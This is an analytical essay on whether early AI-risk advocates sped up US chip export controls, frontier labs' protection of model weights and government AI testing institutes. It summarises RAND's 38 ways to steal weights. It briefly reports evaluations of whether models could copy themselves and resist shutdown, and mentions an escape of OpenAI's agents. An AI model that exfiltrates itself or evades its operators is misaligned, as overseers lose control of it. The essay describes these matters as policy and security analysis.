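On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, which means renting computing power from a data centre in another country. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their end users (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). American companies also need licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The department issued the 132-page rule without the usual period for public comment (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

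Khan proposed checks on cloud computing in January 2021, and the diffusion rule tried to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Trump's officials returned to both problems about 18 months after abolishing that rule. The week before they did, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the department might have held back to protect relations with Beijing, and said he understood both sides.

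The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies based in rival countries to "train advanced SI [super intelligence] models". The people from CSET had long seen computing power this way, but by 2026 an official could have picked up the idea from a newspaper. Three days after the rule came out, Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

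### The loss of specialists

Other people who worked on chip policy have also left, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of losing the early advocates. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, whom he had appointed months earlier to run technology policy at the National Security Council. The administration later closed Feith's directorate, which had done much of the work on the controls under Biden, and replaced it with a team focused on supply chains. In July the State Department closed an office that helped coordinate policy on chips and AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licences. One former official compared the result to building a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists".

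These cuts removed people with ordinary security motives as well as people worried about advanced AI. If the controls weakened afterwards, the reason could be that nobody was left to explain the technical details to the president, regardless of what the departed staff had thought about AI catastrophe. But the cuts also caused tens of thousands of licence applications to pile up, which kept some chips and tools from Chinese buyers even though nobody had decided to be stricter.

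In 2023, while officials were revising the controls, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, one of its modified chips. Under the old process, the other three agencies and the White House blocked the idea. In 2025, however, Huang could take his case directly to the president, and the bureau's head had limited access to the commerce secretary.

### Congress tries to make the controls law

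Congress never had to vote on the 2022 rule, so Congress's later behaviour is useful evidence of motives outside the White House. In 2025 some members tried to add the GAIN AI Act, a chip measure, to the annual defence bill. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and it was removed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

The hawks tried again in 2026. Chow reported in July on a move to add three measures to the next defence bill (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In September, Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with Xi (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Political Wire reported that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December (*Tim Scott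 Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also cover remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
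- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking tools by foreign companies such as ASML, after giving allied governments 150 days to match American rules.

None of this was law by 5 December, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years. The Republican Jim Banks leads the push for the first bill, and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren supports all three. Few of these politicians have reason to share the early advocates' worries about runaway AI.

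Lawmakers' support for the controls is still not wholly independent of the early advocates. Anthropic and campaign groups concerned about AI risk have publicly argued for strict chip controls. The 2022 rule also gave Congress an existing ban to defend, which is easier than creating a new one against Nvidia's opposition. The failure of the GAIN AI Act suggests that lawmakers had their own motive for supporting the controls, but that it was too weak to overcome Nvidia and the president together, at least before the Megaspeed scandal.

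America's allies remain reluctant. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch government's opposition to the MATCH Act, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. The EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed. As in 2022, governments worried about China have not all chosen the same policy.

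### What these events show about motives

The equipment controls are the best evidence of an independent motive, because the Trump administration tightened them in August 2025. Policies can survive through inattention, as many referendum measures did, but inattention cannot explain making them stricter. This supports the earlier estimate that advocates brought these controls forward by a year at most.

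The retreat on chips is weak evidence that the policy depended on the people who designed the 2022 rule, because Trump also gave up controls that his own administration had imposed. He reversed the H20 ban within about four months and dropped the restriction on design software within about two. It is better evidence of his willingness to bargain away controls regardless of who wrote them, and of Nvidia's access to him.

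The period since 2025 also doesn't show what institutions would have wanted in 2022. ChatGPT had made AI a concern for every government by the time Trump returned, so officials who now defend the controls may have a motive they lacked when the rule came out. The controls' survival therefore fits better with the claim that, without early advocates, institutions would have taken the same action later than with the claim that they would have taken it at the same time.

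The H20 ban makes it less likely that AI chip sales to China would have stayed unrestricted for good if Biden's team had never acted, because an administration without the controls' designers was willing to restrict a chip they had allowed. But the ban's reversal suggests that if the controls had begun in 2025, they might not have lasted long.

### Did the controls work?

Whether the advocates deserve credit or blame for their part in the controls depends on whether the controls worked. Supporters can point to China's continuing shortage of advanced chips. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that China would make only about 200,000 of them that year, far fewer than it needed. Memory was another weak point. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that at the end of 2024 Huawei's main AI processors still relied on a type of fast memory made by Samsung that Chinese manufacturers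 had not mastered. The United States banned sales of that memory to China in December 2024.

Critics reply that banned chips still reach China. CSIS describes smuggling operations with orders worth more than $100 million, and Huang, who used to say there was no evidence of diversion, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly at data centres outside China. This evidence is awkward for both sides, because the ban failed to keep the chips from Chinese developers, but those developers would hardly have gone to such trouble if Chinese chips were just as good.

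Some of the leaks in the controls came from their original design. CSIS argues that the 2022 rule relied too heavily on the speed at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after sale. It also argues that the rule's designers underestimated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips. The Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange condition in 2023. The thresholds were probably the part of the rule that owed most to people who followed AI closely, so this mistake reduces the value of having imposed the ban early.

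The equipment controls had gaps too. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, much more advanced than the rule was meant to allow Chinese factories to produce. SMIC had used older machines to print each pattern in several steps. It had also linked a restricted factory to an unrestricted one with an overhead track that carried silicon wafers between them.

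The more serious charge is that the controls strengthened China's chip industry. Nvidia says they enriched Huawei, and Matheny had warned in 2019 that a ban on chips would have this kind of effect. Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 could be a result of the controls, since losing its supply once gave it good reason not to depend on that supply again. But Beijing could also have wanted its own chip industry all along and would then have favoured Chinese chips even without the controls. Chinese planning documents from before October 2022 would help show which explanation is right, especially any that set dates for replacing Nvidia.

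Officials who ran the policy disagree about what it could achieve. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" in December 2024. Sacks criticised the Biden rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. Weeks earlier, Lutnick's figures had suggested that China could not make enough for its own use.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models cannot by itself show whether the controls have held, because it also depends on money, talent and how much each side learns from the other. To estimate how large an effect to expect from the controls, suppose that a leading Chinese developer's computing power would double every six months without them, and that they take away a constant share of it. Losing half would put the developer six months behind where it would otherwise have been, and losing three-quarters would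 put it a year behind. If smuggling and rented chips then raised its computing power from a quarter of the level without controls to half, the delay would shrink from a year to six months.

So the controls can deprive China of most of its chips and still delay its models by only a few months. Whether that delay is worth the drawbacks, including lost sales and Chinese limits on critical minerals, depends partly on how the United States uses the time.

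## Would AI companies have protected their models from theft anyway?

Chip controls required government action, but an AI company can guard its own model weights and has a commercial motive to do so. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs a fraction of a cent per page of text, so a thief avoids nearly all of the expense.

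An invented example shows why a company might pay to prevent some thefts but not others. Suppose criminals have a 15% chance each year of stealing a model, the theft would cost the company $1 billion in lost sales, and $20 million a year would prevent it. The company expects to save $150 million a year, so it pays. Now suppose a foreign intelligence service has the same 15% chance, but stopping it would cost $300 million a year. The company still expects to save only $150 million, so it doesn't pay, even if the theft would also do $10 billion of damage to everyone else and preventing it would be worth $1.65 billion a year to society as a whole.

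A company may lose little when a state steals its model. An intelligence service that uses the model in secret takes few customers away, and newer models soon make the stolen one less valuable. So a company might well buy enough security to guard its trade secrets but not enough to stop a determined state.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND released an interim report in 2023 and the final one in May 2024. It drew on published research and interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways to steal model weights. Some are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others include bribing staff, getting a spy hired, tampering with a supplier's products and breaking in with weapons. One method requires only a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker control a device remotely. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 methods against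 real targets.

The researchers then estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for amateurs, criminals and disgruntled employees but feasible for states. A company that plans only for criminals has no reason to defend against those eight.

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, and each level includes everything required by the levels below it.

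| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Strictly limited access to weights, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
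| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, eight independent layers |

At level 3, a company has to assume that an attacker may already be inside, as an employee or through a flaw that nobody else has found. It keeps the weights in a few controlled places and cuts the number of people who can reach them. Staff use software that lets them run the model but makes copying it difficult, and the most sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company hires an elite outside team to attack its systems.

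The hardware limit at level 4 relies on the large size of the weights. Copying two terabytes out of a data centre would take a little over two days at 10 megabytes per second, but about 230 days at a hundredth of that speed. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they would hinder legitimate work without stopping thieves.

Level 5 requires more than a commercial company would normally accept. Except when the model is serving customers, its weights stay on a network isolated from the outside world. Someone supervises everyone who enters the room, and even approved staff cannot take large amounts of data out. The company develops its own hardware and software or buys them only from extremely reliable suppliers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level, that some of the work might take years, and that companies would probably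 need help from national security agencies.

The best reason to have raised the risk of model theft early is that defences take a long time to build. If a defence takes four years, a company that starts building it only when spies are interested in its models will be unprotected for most of that time.

### Who was behind the RAND report

Early advocates played a large part in producing the report. Jason Matheny co-wrote the interim version and reviewed the final one while running RAND. The acknowledgements also list Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, along with Paul Christiano and the AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Jade Leung. The report says only that "gifts from RAND supporters" paid for the work. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, which makes it a plausible but unconfirmed source of the money.

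People worried about advanced AI seem to have raised the question of how to protect models from theft, with security professionals supplying most of the answers. Of the 32 experts, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, including eight in senior security jobs, and another six were government security specialists. The acknowledgements include Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, and Chris Inglis, a former national cyber director. Many of the measures come from existing government standards, and level 5 requires protection equivalent to that for top secret material.

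The researchers doubted that the answers would have arrived in time without a push. They wrote that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would require investment well beyond "what the default trajectory appears to be". They had a stake in the subject, but they made this forecast in 2024, before anyone could know how far companies would get.

### From a failed job search to company policy

In February 2018, Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert to help its grantees. Sixteen months later it still hadn't found one, and two of its staff published *Information security careers for GCR reduction* on the Effective Altruism Forum (Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019). They urged people concerned about global catastrophic risks (GCRs) to consider training in information security. They feared that theft would put advanced AI in the hands of malicious or careless groups and make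 any race between AI projects more dangerous.

The appeal contains an early version of the distinction between trade secrets and state attackers. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected that specialists who cared about catastrophes might focus more than their colleagues on resisting state attackers. They thought there was already work for 3 to 15 such people, and that more likely than not there would be work for over 25 within ten years. One reader who worked at Google replied that the post had led him to apply for a six-month placement as a security engineer.

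But their explanation for the failed search supports the sceptics. Good security experts could choose among jobs at large technology companies that offered more prestige and six- or seven-figure salaries. The market was already supplying security to firms that could pay for it. Leading AI companies became rich enough after ChatGPT, and could have hired these experts even if no advocate had written a forum post.

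The advocates' network reached at least one company. Jeffrey Ladish, whom Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked for feedback, later worked on Anthropic's security team. Ladish and Heim followed up Zabel and Muehlhauser's post with *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, in which they argued that if nobody can secure the development of very advanced AI, many plans for making it safe will fail. In April 2023 the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced its own change of advice in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*. These links are only weak evidence of influence, because none of them shows that a company improved its security as a result.

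In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who needed it, and set up programmes to detect insider threats. Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, was advising the White House on AI at the time. But a company lawyer with no interest in AI risk could have written this security commitment, and it sets no standard for resisting theft by a foreign state.

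The policy Anthropic published that September did cover states. Before releasing a model that crossed certain danger thresholds, Anthropic intended to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states. In its December policy, OpenAI promised tighter security once a model's risks became high. RAND noted in 2024 that such policies still lacked concrete security plans, and offered its security levels as a rough blueprint.

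An incident at OpenAI shows how differently an advocate and a company could see the same threat. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of its technology. The New York Times reported a year later that executives did not consider the breach a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked for an effective altruist fund before joining OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets.

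| Date | Step | Were ordinary motives enough? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Google discloses an attack from China on its trade secrets | Yes |
| June 2019 | Open Philanthropy staff call for security specialists | No |
| July 2023 | Seven companies promise the White House to protect unreleased weights | Probably |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy aims to make theft expensive for states | Probably not |
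| March 2024 | US prosecutors charge a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets | Yes |
| April 2024 | The US National Security Agency issues advice on securing AI systems | Probably |
| May 2024 | RAND publishes its five levels | No |
| September 2026 | US companies complain to the authorities about copying | Yes |

The National Security Agency would surely have said something about AI in any case, because its job is to protect American secrets. But it published its advice to isolate stored weights after RAND's interim report, so that advice doesn't show what the agency would have recommended on its own.

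### Stolen files and copied answers

The prosecution in the table, of Google software engineer Linwei Ding, did not depend on early advocates, because theft of trade secrets had been a federal crime since 1996. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) notes that intelligence and defence officials had long warned about Chinese efforts to obtain American technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft for taking thousands of pages of confidential information, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

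In August the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions, finding too little proof that he had intentionally worked with the Chinese government, but upheld the trade secret convictions (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing.

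The stolen files concerned AI supercomputing, not model weights, so the case is weak evidence of how well Google guards its models, but it does illustrate the limits of ordinary corporate security. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding took thousands of pages from one of the world's richest technology companies. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and a professional spy in the same job would have been harder to catch.

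Companies have also complained loudly about distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. RAND includes it among the 38 methods because the rival gets much of the model's ability without accessing the weights. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attempts may be fairly simple to stop, but that rivals can also buy other people's conversations with a model. The same month, Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

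Distillation hurts sales directly, so it is a good test of what companies do when they bear the loss themselves. One of Anthropic's defences uses a small model to rewrite the working notes that a larger model produces between steps of a task, so that a rival who collects them learns less. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its defences by training other models on protected transcripts. The protection clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic does not yet consider the defences highly robust. Anthropic had a safety motive as well as a commercial one, since a copied model would lack its safeguards.

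### Do companies with similar assets protect them similarly?

If commercial interest alone determined security, companies with equally valuable models should protect them about equally well. On paper, they all promise some protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that securing model weights is a common element. The twelve include Nvidia, Amazon, Cohere and South Korea's Naver, which have few ties to early advocates. METR, which tests AI models, grew out of a research group that Christiano founded, and it had promoted such policies before most of these companies wrote one.

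The promises vary widely in ambition. Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy uses RAND's scale and recommends up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Elon Musk's company xAI published a policy later that year that aims to stop motivated thieves other than states. Meta spent years publishing the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and RAND points out that securing copies of a model has no value once it is public. Giving weights away can make commercial sense if a company expects to gain more from wide use than from sales.

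Outside ratings vary similarly across companies, but they cover more than security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and fails xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on safety research, governance and transparency, among other things. A company could fail in those areas and still protect its model weights well.

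Advocates would not explain all the differences in security between companies. Google has decades of experience with attackers, and Anthropic sells to businesses that ask suppliers about security. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is more informative because they have similar products and face similar spies. Anthropic has closer ties to the early advocates and published a more detailed security policy sooner. If those ties had made a large difference to its actual defences, they should be clearly stronger than OpenAI's.

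### The level reached by December 2026

It is not clearly ahead. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put both companies at or just below RAND's level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the findings, which came from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said neither had fully reached level 3. Neuberger said the companies could do much more and that somebody should require them to.

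Anthropic objected that RAND made its assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair complaint about precision, since an outsider could easily miss a defence or a weakness. But Anthropic agrees with its critics on the main point. In its own August report, it says its protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or governments using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

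The exclusion of sophisticated insiders may help explain the rating, because level 3 is meant to cover insider threats. Anthropic lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, physical security keys for logging in, and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Security staff at a large bank would recognize most of them. The limit on outgoing data is the most distinctive, because it depends on the size of the weights. RAND's scale does not require a hardware version of this limit until level 4. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders cannot tell how well they work.

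Suppliers are another weak point. At level 3, a supplier's security is supposed to match the company's own. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a digital key, which let them use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They never reached the weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of discovering it.

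Maintaining the same level of security may also become harder. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes off easier ways to exploit its models, such as distillation and anonymous accounts. New data centres give thieves more places to attack, and AI is improving attackers' skills faster than companies are improving their defences.

### Protecting trade secrets

Most of the protection up to level 2, and a good part of level 3, would probably have come anyway. Companies had valuable secrets, had money to hire specialists after ChatGPT, and could take legal action against employees who stole. Copying by rivals gave them another reason to act. Early advocates may have brought this protection forward by a few months across the industry, and by perhaps a year at Anthropic, where people who shared their concerns worked on security early on.

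The best argument against this estimate is the slow progress towards level 3. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake apparently hadn't finished the work two and a half years after RAND described it. Earlier leaks also support this argument. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which the company had meant only for approved researchers, and in January 2024 Mistral confirmed the leak of a model close to GPT-4 in performance. Perhaps AI companies in a race neglect even the security that is in their own financial interest, in which case the estimate understates how much the advocates' pressure mattered.

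This argument is somewhat persuasive for level 3, but less so for the basics. Meta and Mistral both gave other models away, so they had weaker reasons than OpenAI or Anthropic to guard every copy. If the race explains why companies neglect security, it has also limited what advocates could achieve, since the company they influenced most is no closer to finishing level 3 than its main rival.

### Stopping a state

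The advocates deserve more credit for the vocabulary. Without RAND's report, somebody would eventually have adapted government security standards to AI models, but the chance that a comparably detailed scale would have existed by the end of 2025 is perhaps one in three. RAND's influence on how people discuss the problem is easy to trace because Google DeepMind's policy and the December 2026 reviews both use its levels.

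The advocates probably also led companies to adopt the aim of stopping states from stealing models sooner. Anthropic adopted a version of it in September 2023. Without the advocates, companies might plausibly have started in January 2025, when a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek alarmed Washington about Chinese competition. They might also have started in mid-2026. That June, the head of the industry's Frontier Model Forum testified to a House subcommittee (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). In August, *Out of Bounds* (Mehta 2026), written for the think tank CSIS, argued that the escape of OpenAI's agents had exposed deep flaws in the cybersecurity of frontier AI companies. These dates suggest a speed-up of one to three years, and my best guess is about two.

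A sceptic can answer that technology companies were defending themselves against states long before anyone worried about the theft of AI weights. After an attack from China, which it disclosed in 2010, Google rebuilt its network so that devices inside the office got no special trust. RAND's scale includes versions of this approach, known as zero trust, from level 1 to level 4. Defence contractors have also guarded secrets from foreign spies for decades. On this view, state attackers were an obvious threat, and AI companies would have planned for them as soon as their models were worth stealing.

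This objection is strong for Google but weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were young companies without that history. It also depends on somebody paying for defences that cost a company more than they save it. A government could pay or make the companies pay, but by late 2026 security agencies' interest had not led to an adequate requirement. On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging the US government, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, to stop treating the security of AI companies as a private business decision.

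Competition makes it hard for any one company to go first. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that real assurance would take level 5, but that even a safety-minded company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because less careful rivals would put it under pressure to move quickly. Early advocates got the target set sooner, but no company has met it, so their work has so far not brought real protection from the most capable states any earlier. It could still save time if a government or a group of companies decides to pay for level 4 or 5, because the list of measures already exists. The slowest measures, such as new hardware and data centres built around isolated networks, would still take years.

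## Would governments have set up teams to test AI models anyway?

AI companies have less reason to let outsiders test their models than to protect them from theft. At the start of 2021, no government is known to have been testing general-purpose AI models for dangerous abilities. By the end of 2024, Britain and the United States had teams that tested some models before release, and ten public bodies belonged to an international network of AI safety institutes.

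### Testing before the institutes

Jess Whittlestone, of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made an early case for public testing in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They urged governments to measure AI systems continuously instead of gathering experts whenever a new system surprised them. They predicted that without such measurements, governments would pass hurried and ill-informed laws, and companies would pay for measurements that suited their own interests.

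Whittlestone and Clark proposed modest pilot projects for governments, such as checking which people AI datasets represent, holding competitions to find flaws in vision systems, or keeping a record of harms. They also said that governments should not seek privileged access to companies' systems, and should test only what an ordinary customer could buy. The British institute's most valuable asset was access to models before release, so it was not modelled on their paper.

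Other advocates worked out how to test for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals, which later became METR, was a team at Paul Christiano's research centre. It examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether they could copy themselves to other computers, acquire resources and adapt to attempts to stop them.

Public bodies were already testing AI for other reasons. Whittlestone and Clark's main example was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. In 2019 it published tests of more than a hundred face-recognition systems, many of which worked less well for some groups than for others. Congress later told NIST to write a general framework for managing AI risks, which it published as voluntary guidance in January 2023. The Pentagon has required testing of autonomous weapons since 2012, mainly to make sure they do what their commanders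 intend. In October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for testing before deployment. One of its co-authors, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, became a sharp critic of the early advocates.

Public testing of AI therefore had supporters whose reasons were unrelated to fears of AI escaping human control. They wanted to find discrimination, unreliable products and weapons that misfired. None of these programmes was designed to test whether a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon or evade its operators' control.

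### A British taskforce changes its job

On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go on infrastructure for these models and on buying them for public services. Ministers wanted economic growth and "sovereign" British capabilities. They promised to work on safety too, largely so that businesses and the public would trust AI enough to use it. Pieters (2023) shared the news with effective altruists the next day in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, and thought growth was the main motive.

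Eight weeks later, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research the taskforce's new priority before an international summit planned for the autumn. Hogarth, the new chair, was a technology investor who had warned in the Financial Times that April against a race to "God-like AI". He had also invested early in Anthropic, and he sold his stake after taking the job.

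In September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, and on 2 November, at the end of the summit at Bletchley Park, it became the AI Safety Institute. The science department kept the group's original jobs of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

| | April 2023 | November 2023 |
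|---|---|---|
| Name | Foundation Model Taskforce | AI Safety Institute |
| Main job | Build British capability and spread the use of AI | Test advanced models and research their safety |
| Reason for safety work | Mostly to win public trust | To avoid being surprised by dangerous advances |
| Access to unreleased models | Not mentioned | Promised by leading companies |

The April plan is a fair guide to what Britain would have done from ordinary motives, and it contains no programme for testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

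The turning point seems to have been a meeting on 24 May between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". This was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged an existential risk from AI, according to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to this meeting. Sunak remembers the company heads saying that the pace of progress surprised even them.

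TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account of the meeting, based on two people with knowledge of it. After polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his guests by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He then got each of them to agree to let his government test their models before release.

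The dates in this story don't quite fit, because the declaration became public on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or his officials may have merged two memories. If the story is roughly right, it connects the advocates to the decision. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the declaration, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy a few months earlier. But the signatures of three company heads probably impressed Sunak more than anything a nonprofit could have written alone.

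Critics suspected that the companies were steering Sunak. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) argued that large technology firms gain when politicians worry about future catastrophes, because this draws attention away from present harms. The companies gave up little, since the tests were voluntary and the institute had no power to block a release. But in TIME's account, Sunak raised the risks and asked for access, so commercial interest explains the companies' agreement better than it explains his request.

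Turning the promise into tests took months. British officials first asked for the model weights, and the companies refused because they had spent millions protecting them from theft. Two safeguards that advocates wanted, lab security and government testing, were in conflict. The officials soon found that they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface and dropped the request. They still worried that a company might watch the tests and adjust its model to pass, so the companies agreed not to log what the testers did.

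### Recruits and advisers

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, a doctoral student named Nitarshan Rajkumar who had joined in April. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) reports that by 7 September the team included people from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who works on keeping AI systems under control, helped plan the research, and Christiano joined the advisory board.

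In October the taskforce recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI, where she had worked on how to govern very advanced AI. She had earlier co-written the Oxford review of American policy tools, to which Saif Khan of CSET also contributed. Leung took a big pay cut to become the institute's chief technology officer, according to a TIME profile.

Byline Times reported that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist organisations. It also pointed out that Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, his employer at the time. The science department did not reply to the newspaper's questions. These links show where the taskforce looked for staff, but they are weaker evidence about who decided its purpose, because the government had turned it towards safety before most of these people arrived.

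Three of the advisory board's first seven members were national-security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They had an obvious interest in whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

The taskforce's outside partners are a useful guide to who could have done the work without early advocates. The second progress report on the *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) lists eleven. Five were AI safety groups or had large grants from Open Philanthropy: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research and RAND. The other six included Trail of Bits, a security firm that could test models' hacking abilities; Gryphon Scientific, which knew about biological risks; and the Collective Intelligence Project, which was to help with social effects. The taskforce relied on ARC Evals and Apollo to study whether people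 could lose control of a model.

### Was ChatGPT enough?

Apart from advocacy, the obvious explanation for why governments set up teams to test AI models is the release of ChatGPT. In the foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the minister, Michelle Donelan, called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Her statement is some evidence for this explanation, although ministers would rather say they responded to a historic event than to lobbying.

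ChatGPT very probably explains why Britain set aside so much money for AI in 2023. It doesn't explain as well what the money was spent on, because ministers still wanted to build and use models in their April plan, which came after ChatGPT's release. A sceptic can reply that the shock took a few months to sink in, and that a frightened government might then have turned to safety without any help. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) does describe policymakers as being in a state of panic by June. But much of that panic was about the extinction declaration, which advocates had organised, and the technology frightened people partly because others had spent years explaining what might go wrong.

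The response to Sputnik also suggests that the advocates mattered, because a government can find money within weeks of a shock but needs people who already know how to spend it. After the Soviet launch in 1957, the United States built NASA largely out of an existing aeronautics agency with thousands of employees. When Britain set up its team to test AI models, it had Rajkumar rather than an agency to build on.

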